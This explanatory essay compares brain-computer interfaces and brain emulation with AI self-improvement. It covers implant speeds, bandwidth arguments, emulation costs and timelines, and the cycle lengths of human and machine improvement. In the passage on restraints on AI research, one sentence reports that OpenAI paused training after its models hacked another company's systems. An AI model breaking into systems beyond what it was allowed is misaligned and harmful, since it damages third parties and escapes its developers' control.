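By 2023 a Stanford team had decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, as Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* reports. Most of the progress since then has been in reliability. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026) identifies Card and colleagues' participant as Casey Harrell. He used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years with no researcher present. He produced almost 2 million words at an average of 56 per minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including the 13% that he corrected himself.

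The Next Web reports a speed of 56 words per minute alongside an accuracy of 99%, but the two figures come from different conditions. Harrell's accuracy passed 99% when he voiced sentences shown on a screen, at 30.6 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he finds less tiring, his speed rose to 49.7 words per minute and his accuracy fell to 96.5%.

Neuralink announced a faster result on 28 October 2026. One participant in its speech trial reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of the words wrong. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that the company has not published a peer-reviewed paper on the result or said what kind of task the participant did. The electrode count is also uncertain. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, whereas Geekweek Interia's *Pierwszy taki implant mózgowy od Elona Muska*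 gives 3,000 channels for the speech trial.

The best peer-reviewed result for typing comes from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). Two people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard, and software decoded the attempted movements into letters. The top speed was 22 words per minute, nearly as fast as the average person texts, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

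| Result | Task | People | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Copying sentences aloud | 1 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues | Copying sentences silently | 1 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink (company figures) | Attempted speech | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |
| *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* | Attempted typing | 2 | up to 22 | 1.6% |

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the right square out of 64 conveys 6 bits. Harrell managed 2.90 bits per second. Neuralink's participants have done better, according to the company's figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Several have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people average with a mouse, and one, Nick, went above 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words per minute by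 assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

Nick's score is the only one of these that exceeds an able-bodied average, and only by a small margin. Everyday speech runs at 90 to 170 words per minute, according to the 2024 review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, so even Neuralink's 75 is below the slow end of that range. These are remarkable gains for people who had lost their voices, but a healthy volunteer would undergo brain surgery and then speak more slowly through the implant than without it.

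### Neuralink, its rivals and Merge Labs

Neuralink's implant records through very thin threads that a surgical robot inserts into the cortex, and it needs no cable through the skin. By January 2026 it had 21 participants, and its trials now run in four countries, but no health regulator has approved it for general use. The hardware has become more dependable. In the first patient, threads pulled back from the brain and left only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports the higher figure for the second patient. Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

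Neuralink's plans go well beyond these results. It wants to reach 140 words per minute in its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that in January 2026 Musk also promised an implant with three times the capability by the end of the year, and a visual implant called Blindsight that awaits regulatory approval.

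Neuralink has also linked an implant to Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies. One participant can now send Grok commands, and it carries out the tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes this as a prototype for which the company has published no figures on speed or accuracy. The participant instructs Grok in words, as anyone with a keyboard does. The implant replaces his hands and voice, but Grok's reasoning still happens outside his brain, so the link falls short of a merger.

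One rival, BrainGate, is a consortium of universities and the US Department of Veterans Affairs that ran both the Harrell study and the typing study. Two others, the companies Synchron and Paradromics, are developing smaller devices. China approved the first commercial implant of this kind in 2026. Paradromics' web page *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, based on the company's own benchmark. That figure measures how much information the device collects, and no one has communicated at close to that speed.

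Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the company's first large funding round, which press reports put at about $250 million. The founders include Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who have worked on new kinds of interface. Altman takes part in a personal capacity. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), the company wants to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by ultrasound, and avoid placing implants in brain tissue. AI software would interpret the noisy signals. The work grew out of Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit whose ultrasound device images brain activity over a wider range than electrodes can. Imaging brain activity is still a long way from decoding a sentence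 from it, and Merge Labs has yet to show that a person can communicate through its technology.

### How many bits does a person need?

Both companies promise more bandwidth, meaning more information per second between brain and machine. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for the field, argues that people will gradually lose control of AI unless bandwidth increases, because AI is becoming more capable while people still steer it through keyboards, screens and clicks.

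A rough calculation shows how wide the present channel is. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the real figure is between 1.0 and 1.5 bits, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. Take one bit per character and six characters per word, counting the space. Then

bits per second = words per minute × 6 ÷ 60.

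Typing at 60 words per minute conveys about 6 bits per second, and reading at 250 words per minute conveys about 25. Harrell's everyday speech comes to 5.6 bits per second, Neuralink's best speech result to 7.5, and its target of 140 words per minute to 14. Assuming 1.5 bits per character instead of 1 would raise all of these figures by half. Musk is right that people take in words several times faster than they can type them. Neuralink's target would only match the speed of ordinary conversation.

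The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister think this slowness comes from the person rather than the fingers. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and found rates of around 10 bits per second in all of them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that this number measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The senses take in far more. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the light-sensitive cones in one eye produce about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than a hundred million times the rate of behaviour.

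Other researchers dispute the estimate, and there are good reasons to treat it with care. It leaves out most of the work of carrying out an action. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, but each turn also needs precise control of grip, force and joints. All the behaviour in the survey also passed through hands, mouths and eyes, so, as Jiang points out, it can't rule out a faster stream of plans in the head that the body is too slow to express.

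Jiang still doubts that such a stream could run hundreds or thousands of times faster than behaviour. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies, possibly because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain had to keep time with them. If so, the brain's timing suits a body that acts at roughly its current speed. This evidence is indirect, and only a better interface could settle the question.

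Bits are also a poor measure of a thought's value. An expert who answers "no" to a colleague's question sends at most one bit, but that answer may save a year of work. A short message can be this useful because both people already share a language and much of the same knowledge. For the same reason, a person might steer a powerful machine with very few bits, although whether such a slow human partner would be useful is a separate question.

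### Why a faster link need not make thought faster

Suppose a scientist spends 50 minutes thinking through a problem and 10 minutes typing 600 words about it. An interface ten times as fast as a keyboard would cut the typing to one minute and the whole job from 60 minutes to 51. An infinitely fast one would cut it to 50. In general, if communication takes up a share *s* of the time and an interface makes it *k* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

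1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If *s* is one sixth, the result cannot exceed 1.2 for any value of *k*. A greater gain requires a task that is mostly communication or a change in the thinking itself.

Some tasks may be mostly communication even if they don't appear to be. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) imagines someone adjusting many settings of a calculation by thought while watching the results change. People may avoid this style of thinking today only because every adjustment takes too much effort. A fast interface would make it practical, but we couldn't detect that benefit by timing how people work now. Even so, he mostly doesn't see how better output could greatly increase intelligence.

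Jiang describes another limit on output. As electrodes multiply, a device picks up words that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back, along with moods and half-formed intentions. These signals expose private mental states and help a computer predict what the user will do, but they are not yet things the user wants to say. If the user chooses which of them to communicate, the rate of communication depends on how quickly the user can decide. Letting software choose makes the output faster but less clearly the user's own.

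### The case against enhancement by implant

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that interfaces were unlikely to become enhancements for healthy people any time soon. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients treated with electrodes deep in the brain did worse than comparison patients on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A person with severe paralysis may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return.

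Neuralink reported no serious device-related harm among its 21 participants as of January 2026. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much. A device that seriously harmed one person in eight would still have about a 6% chance of harming none of the 21. If Merge Labs can keep implants out of brain tissue, that would answer much of the safety objection.

Bostrom's other objection, which would apply even if the surgery were perfectly safe, is that healthy people already have excellent channels into the brain. He put the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is specialised for interpreting what it sends. Reading uses only about 25 bits per second. The bottleneck must therefore be in how the brain makes sense of the words, and an implant that delivered more of them would not relieve it. To use the extra data, a person would need upgrades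 to nearly every part of the brain involved in thinking. Engineers who could build those upgrades would have something close to a human-level AI, which they could run more easily outside the skull.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, extend the argument to learning in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already deliver information to the brain in a form it can use. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the "data format" in which the brain holds them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such an implant possible in principle, but they worry that a partial understanding of the format might help AI researchers before biologists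 could complete it.

Each person's brain stores physical skills in its own format. Jiang considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, which are fitted together through practice. Stimulation might speed up that practice. Jiang sets aside factual knowledge, where the body matters less. But people connect the same fact to different memories, so an engineer would still need to know how each brain had stored its existing knowledge.

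### Adding to the brain instead of feeding it

Supporters can reply that these objections assume the wrong kind of interface. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly consider a device that delivers finished information to an unchanged brain, but a device could instead take part in the thinking.

Kurzweil makes the most ambitious proposal. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Nearer* that Znews published in Vietnamese, he proposes connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to simulated neurons in the cloud. These would serve as extra layers of cortex and allow more abstract thought. He compares the step with the last great growth of the human cortex, about two million years ago. He estimates that millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections would be enough, because the interface could ignore the brain's lower-level activity. He expects nanobots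 to provide these connections in the 2030s.

Going from 1,024 electrodes in early 2024 to 10 million connections by the end of 2039 would take a little over thirteen doublings, or about one every fourteen months. If the speech implant really has 3,000 channels, Neuralink's pace so far is closer to one doubling every twenty months. Reaching that number of connections is also easier than the rest of Kurzweil's proposal. The proposal would add the machinery Bostrom demands, not just more data, but it also implies Bostrom's conclusion, because someone must first build artificial cortex that thinks. That cortex would then have to learn to work with one particular brain, whose format nobody can read.

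Benson-Tilsen's *Prosthetic connectivity* proposes linking existing parts of the brain with wires, which avoids the problem of building new cortex. Electrodes in one part would detect pulses, and the wires would carry them to electrodes that stimulate another part, without a computer interpreting them. Long nerve fibres fill more than half of the cerebrum, and fast ones are thick, so space may have limited how well distant regions can communicate. Wires might take up less room. Evolution couldn't use wires, so Algernon's law gives no reason to expect a hidden drawback to using them.

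A million new links, however, would add only half a percent to the more than 200 million fibres that already join the two halves of the brain. Inserting each electrode also kills some cells. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests a smaller variant that would connect regions with few or no existing links, where tens of thousands of wires might matter. For example, signals from areas involved in abstract thought could go to the visual cortex, which might learn to find patterns in them. He calls this pure speculation and advises against trying it without much more study. An ordinary electrode can make neurons fire but may be unable to suppress their firing, as many natural connections do. The brain may also already have every link it can use.

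Both proposals rely on the brain learning to use connections that no one has programmed for it, and there is some evidence that it can. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster of the two people in the typing study began at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice. The decoder kept the same architecture and its accuracy stayed level, so much of the gain probably came from him. The brain can also learn to use new inputs. People with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, come to understand speech from a signal much coarser than a healthy ear provides.

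In both cases, though, the brain relearned a job it already had, with clear feedback about its mistakes. Nobody has shown that it can learn a new kind of abstract thought from a new source of signals. The best argument for trying is that a direct input always reaches the same neurons. On a screen full of numbers, a viewer has to find the relevant one and look at it, and complex data with no natural layout may look random. An implant could send each number to its own fixed group of neurons, and the brain might learn to use the numbers without searching for them.

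### An experiment that would show enhancement

Existing trials compare what people can do with an implant to what they can do without a voice or the use of their hands, so they measure restoration. Musk has predicted that an implant will let people move a cursor faster than any professional gamer. That would improve on the hand, but it would be little evidence about whether an implant can improve thinking.

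To test whether a brain implant improves thinking, researchers could have people with normal sight, speech and movement use the same AI system through an implant and through the best available screen, keyboard and microphone. Everyone would train for the same number of hours. The problems would be unfamiliar and need long reasoning but a short answer, such as finding the flaw in a proof, so that the implant could not do better just by transmitting information faster. The AI would also attempt every problem alone, because a high score might otherwise reflect only the AI's ability.

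A link between brain regions would allow a cleaner test, because no outside computer would contribute answers. Participants would take equivalent reasoning tests with the link switched on and off, in random order and without knowing whether it was on. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, about fifteen participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. Neuralink had implanted its device in more people than that by January 2026. Participants would need months of practice with the link before testing, and the researchers would have to repeat the tests a year later, because a new device can temporarily raise scores just by making people try harder.

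## Could people be moved onto computers before machines surpass them?

Brain emulation would go further than an implant and replace the whole brain with software. An emulated person could run on faster computers, make copies of themselves and alter their own mind. This could keep people ahead of machines, but only if someone emulates a person before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Even then, the emulation would at first be no cleverer than the person it came from.

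### What counts as an emulation

In May 2007, specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing met in Oxford to work out what brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), whose definitions researchers still use. It defines a simulation of a brain as something that only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal process.

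Their notation makes the difference exact. Let *x* be the state of the brain, meaning everything about it that affects what it does next. At each moment the inputs *I*, such as sights and sounds, change the state by a rule *f*, and a rule *g* turns the state into outputs *O*, such as movements:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A simulation can use any rules that produce the right outputs, *O*, but an emulation must use *f*, the original system's rule for how its state changes, or a rule that matches it state for state. Perfect agreement is impossible in practice because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

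*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

### From tissue to a running model

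To emulate a particular brain, engineers need to know its state and the rules by which that state changes. Most of the information about its state comes from scanning. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A human brain would need 30 to 40 million slices. The process destroys the brain, and whether the emulation would be the same person is a separate question.

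Expansion microscopy is a newer alternative. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times, so that optical microscopes can pick out single synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. They can also stain the swollen tissue to reveal which proteins a synapse contains, whereas electron microscopes show shapes very well but almost no chemistry.

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, producing a wiring diagram called a connectome. People have to correct the places where the software has joined two cells or split one. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, these corrections took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

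The next step is to infer how much input makes each neuron fire, how strongly each synapse acts on its target, and how that strength changes with use. Modellers would like to fit these values to recordings made from the same brain while it was alive. Without recordings, they have to infer them from the brain's structure and chemistry, which leaves many values possible.

Finally, a computer updates every neuron in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements. Researchers check the model against brain activity that they did not use to fit it. They also compare its behaviour with the animal's, including when they switch particular neurons on or off.

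### What researchers have mapped and run

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About half | Crawling in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 130,000 | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Responses during feeding and grooming |
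| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples from patients | 86 billion simplified neurons, far below real speed |

The human brain has more than 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and over 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Even in the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts have fully corrected the map for only 104 of the roughly 16,000 identified cells.

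The worm is the best test of the method because its wiring diagram has been available since 1986. Tracing the diagram took 15 years, and 40 years after its publication nobody has a faithful emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, names BAAIWorm as the most advanced model of a whole organism. BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn to associate a smell with food as real worms do. It also doesn't represent any particular worm.

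Fly models built from the connectome correctly predict how some circuits respond. MindStudio's *What Is Brain Emulation?*, a software company's blog post, reports that a company called Eon Systems has run a working emulation of the entire fly brain. This claim is much stronger than the research literature supports. According to the 2026 analysis, early simulations are promising in specific circuits, but emulation of the whole fly is still out of reach.

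In 2024, the largest human-scale brain simulation so far ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, about 120 times slower than real time. It shows that computers can handle that many simple units, but it can't be a copy of anyone, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The worm's connectome was mapped long ago, but it has not been enough to emulate the animal, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues, who used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring. Worm neurons also release small proteins that drift to other cells and change how those cells respond, and the worm has genes for more than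 300 of these proteins.

Two synapses that look identical under an electron microscope can contain different receptors, so one may respond strongly to a signal that barely affects the other.

Learning is harder still to emulate, because it changes the brain on several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and researchers understand this fairly well. Synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily over seconds, and more lastingly over minutes or hours. Over days and weeks, some synapses disappear and others form. Most models leave out the slower changes. Without them, an emulated person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

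To add learning to a brain model, modellers need rules of the form "a neuron of this type, in this state, receiving these inputs, will be in that state an hour later". They can't easily observe these changes in a brain, because imaging tissue in enough detail to see single synapses destroys it, so they can look only once. They could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and take them apart at chosen times. Nobody knows how many such measurements they would need, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to 10 billion.

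Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all alter the chemistry of learning, and they can change a person's moods and memory without making them incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be recognisable at first but gradually drift from the original. Testing would be unlikely to catch this drift easily because it would take months to appear.

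### How soon could it happen?

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, and the 2026 analysis estimates that scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might cut that to 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the fast optics with the necessary resolution.

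The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion.

Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could appear in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He would not be surprised if the mouse took ten years longer, or the human 20 to 50 years longer. His human emulation would probably be a generic brain with fixed synapses, and the 2026 analysis points out that such a model would not preserve anyone's personality. The analysis also predicts that artificial general intelligence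 (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do, will arrive within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10.

### What an emulated person would gain

The clearest advantage of emulation is copying. An enhanced child needs more than twenty years to become a researcher, but an emulated researcher could become a hundred researchers, all remembering the same training, as soon as there were computers to run them. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention back-ups, which would let an emulated person survive an accident that destroyed their computer.

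The gain in speed may be smaller than people often assume. Each step of an emulation covers 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before they start the next. At *N* times human speed, they have 100/*N* microseconds for each step. According to the 2026 analysis, 20,000 H100s, a common AI chip, would take about 11 microseconds to update the neurons alone. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times, the step is too short even for the neurons. Better chips would raise the limit, but beyond a hundred times, a single message across the network would use up the whole step.

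An emulated person could also edit their own mind. They could change a copy of it, test the copy and return to the old version if the change was harmful, although the copy might be a person who suffered from the mistake. If emulated researchers knew what to change, Pearce's loop of self-improvement would no longer have to wait for gene editors to reach billions of living cells.

The economist Robin Hanson has modelled how copying emulated people would affect the economy. Labour now grows slowly, however many machines firms build, because workers take so long to raise and train. If a firm could turn each new computer into a skilled worker by loading an emulation onto it, labour would grow as fast as factories could make computers. Under Hanson's equations, the world economy would then double in months, compared with roughly twenty years now. Competition among the copies would push their wages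 down towards the cost of running them. His essay *Emulations Go Foom* is part of a long debate about explosive growth between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues.

Hanson's economy depends on emulations being cheaper than human workers, but the first ones would be far more expensive. Running one on 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, against about $200 for a senior human professional. If computing costs halved every two years, emulations would take about eleven years to match that wage at five times human speed and about fifteen at normal speed. They would also have to compete with AI, which would be much cheaper than both emulations and human workers, according to the 2026 analysis.

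### Yudkowsky's argument about which comes first

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky considers a plan to scan people into computers, upgrade them slowly until they are superintelligent, and only then let anyone build AI. He thinks AI would almost certainly arrive before the plan succeeded, for four reasons:

1. An emulation has to reproduce every biological detail that affects thinking, however wasteful, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself uses.
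2. A technology that can scan a whole brain in enough detail to run it would have been producing detailed pictures of neural circuits for years beforehand, and researchers would have learned from them.
3. To make an emulation more intelligent, engineers must understand how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence.
4. Evolution did not design the brain for modification. Small chemical changes can already cause serious mental illness, so an upgrade might leave a person cleverer but insane.

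By the time engineers could safely upgrade an emulated person, they would already have more than enough computing power, and probably enough science, to build an AI.

Yudkowsky compares upgrading people to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 because aerodynamics seems too intimidating. A bird made ten times longer in every direction weighs a thousand times as much, but its wings have only a hundred times the area, so each square metre of wing must hold up ten times the weight. The engineer would still need aerodynamics to redesign the bird's wings, bones and muscles, and would also have to keep it alive throughout. Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to build the 747 first and then, "metaphorically speaking", have it upgrade the bird. He doesn't claim that upgrading people is impossible, and he says he isn't strongly confident that AI is easier than every form of human enhancement.

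### Does the argument hold?

The point about computing power has held up well. The 2026 analysis estimates that an efficient emulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second, compared with Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ for doing the brain's cognitive work by any method. On these figures, anyone who can run one emulation has 300 to 1,000 times the computing power that a human-level AI would need, if the AI's software were as efficient as Carlsmith assumes. Both estimates are uncertain, but a gap would remain even if either were wrong by a large factor.

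The point about knowledge is weaker for copying. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but not a theory of why the parts are arranged as they are. Similarly, someone who copied a bird cell by cell would not need to understand aerodynamics. Learning the rules for synapses still takes a great deal of biology, as the worm shows, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Copying alone could therefore produce many digital people who think somewhat faster than biological humans, as long as someone could pay to run them.

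Upgrading emulated people would also require knowing which changes would help. Without a theory, they could still test changes on copies of themselves, by trial and error as in evolution. But some harmful changes would take weeks to show, and running a copy through a month of experience at five times human speed would take six days and cost nearly $6 million. Thousands of trials would cost billions of dollars, while AI developers can run comparable experiments on their own systems for much less.

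Yudkowsky's comparison also suggests that people must understand flight before they can build a flying machine, but the Montgolfier brothers flew hot-air balloons while believing that smoke lifted them. Modern AI developers similarly train large networks on huge amounts of data and often can't explain the methods the networks learn. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, allowed that AI might arise this way, through a build-up of working algorithms that nobody understood deeply. A machine can also leave out most of the biology. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* notes that aeroplanes have fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping wings. If AI requires less understanding than Yudkowsky's comparison implies, his conclusion that AI would come first becomes more likely, because upgrading a brain has not become any easier.

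His argument also leaves out money and effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. With comparable funding, emulation might arrive much sooner, though training the staff and building the laboratories would take years. Partial results might also help AI researchers first by giving them brain-inspired designs to copy, as *Superintelligence 27* warns in its summary of Bostrom's book.

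AI could bring emulation forward. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent software has cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, making it affordable to correct the tracing of a cubic millimetre. AGI might remove the correction bottleneck entirely and design better experiments, but it could not speed up the chemistry or the cells much. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, preparing a brain takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. According to the 2026 analysis, human emulation would therefore come at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year after.

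An AI that helped develop emulations would have reached human-level ability before the first person was emulated. For emulations to arrive before machines surpass people, governments would have to halt further AI progress while work on emulation continued. The 2026 analysis gives a roughly 1% chance that countries agree to such a halt and emulations also prove useful for safety.

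## Would a machine's self-improvement outrun an enhanced human's?

Unless someone emulates a person first, people who hope to keep pace with machines will have to do it with mostly biological brains. Good's loop could run both in these brains and in machines. How fast either loop runs depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes.

### Where the two loops differ

A round of improvement takes 20 to 25 years for people enhanced before birth, while AI developers release new models every few months. Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, a Russian news report on an article in *Science China Information Sciences*, notes that engineers can rework a model's architecture and redeploy it worldwide within weeks.

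Developers can also test a change quickly by trying it on a small model, and drop it if it fails. These experiments use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A programmer soon knows whether new code makes a model run faster, but a new architecture may need a long training run before anyone can judge it. A geneticist who changes an embryo's genome has to wait years, until the child is old enough to take a meaningful intelligence test.

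Once a change to a model works, the developer can put it into every running copy. The AI developer Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A laboratory could also reproduce a successful human genome, but every child who received it would need parents, schooling and twenty years to grow up, and would have to learn from scratch whatever the first child knew.

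The brain also has physical limits that engineers can't easily change. Neurons fire at most 100 to 200 times a second, as Rambler reports, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second. Chips switch billions of times a second, at least five million times as often. That ratio greatly overstates the difference in thinking speed, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires, which takes a chip many operations. The estimates for brain emulation were below ten times human speed on 20,000 chips.

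Room to grow probably matters more than speed. The skull limits the size of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a developer can keep adding chips as long as someone supplies the money and electricity. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent of all three improvements. Genetic enhancement would let people make some of them for the first time, but only once per generation.

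Law and ethics restrict experiments on humans far more than experiments on machines. A failed gene edit may leave a child ill for life, whereas a developer can delete a failed model. Hsu expected ethics to slow machine research too, but so far the restraints on AI have had other causes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

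### Why the length of a cycle matters so much

A simple model shows what these differences could add up to. Let ability start at 1. If each cycle raises it by a share *g* and takes *T* years, then

ability after *t* years = (1 + *g*)^(*t*/*T*).

The table gives the result after twenty years for several cycle lengths.

| Length of a cycle | Cycles in 20 years | Gain of 1% per cycle | Gain of 10% per cycle | Gain of 100% per cycle |
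|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| 40 months | 6 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 64 |
| 1 year | 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | about 1 million |
| 4 months | 60 | 1.8 | 304 | about 10¹⁸ |

The formula overstates how fast enhanced humans would improve, because children contribute nothing to research until they grow up. Even with that bias in humans' favor, cycle length has the largest effect on the result. A human generation twice as able as its parents would be an extraordinary success, but a machine that gained just 1% every four months would match it in 25 years.

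The four-month row corresponds to a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the time horizon would double 60 times in twenty years, which is less than one human generation. If progress were ten times slower, it would still double six times, a 64-fold increase.

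Nobody knows how to convert IQ points into time horizons, so the comparison is between numbers of cycles rather than amounts of intelligence. A time horizon 64 times as long does not make a machine 64 times as clever. The four-month doubling rate also could not meaningfully continue for twenty years, because 60 doublings from 16 hours would give tasks lasting about 150,000 times the age of the universe. Six doublings would give about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, which is a realistic length for a task.

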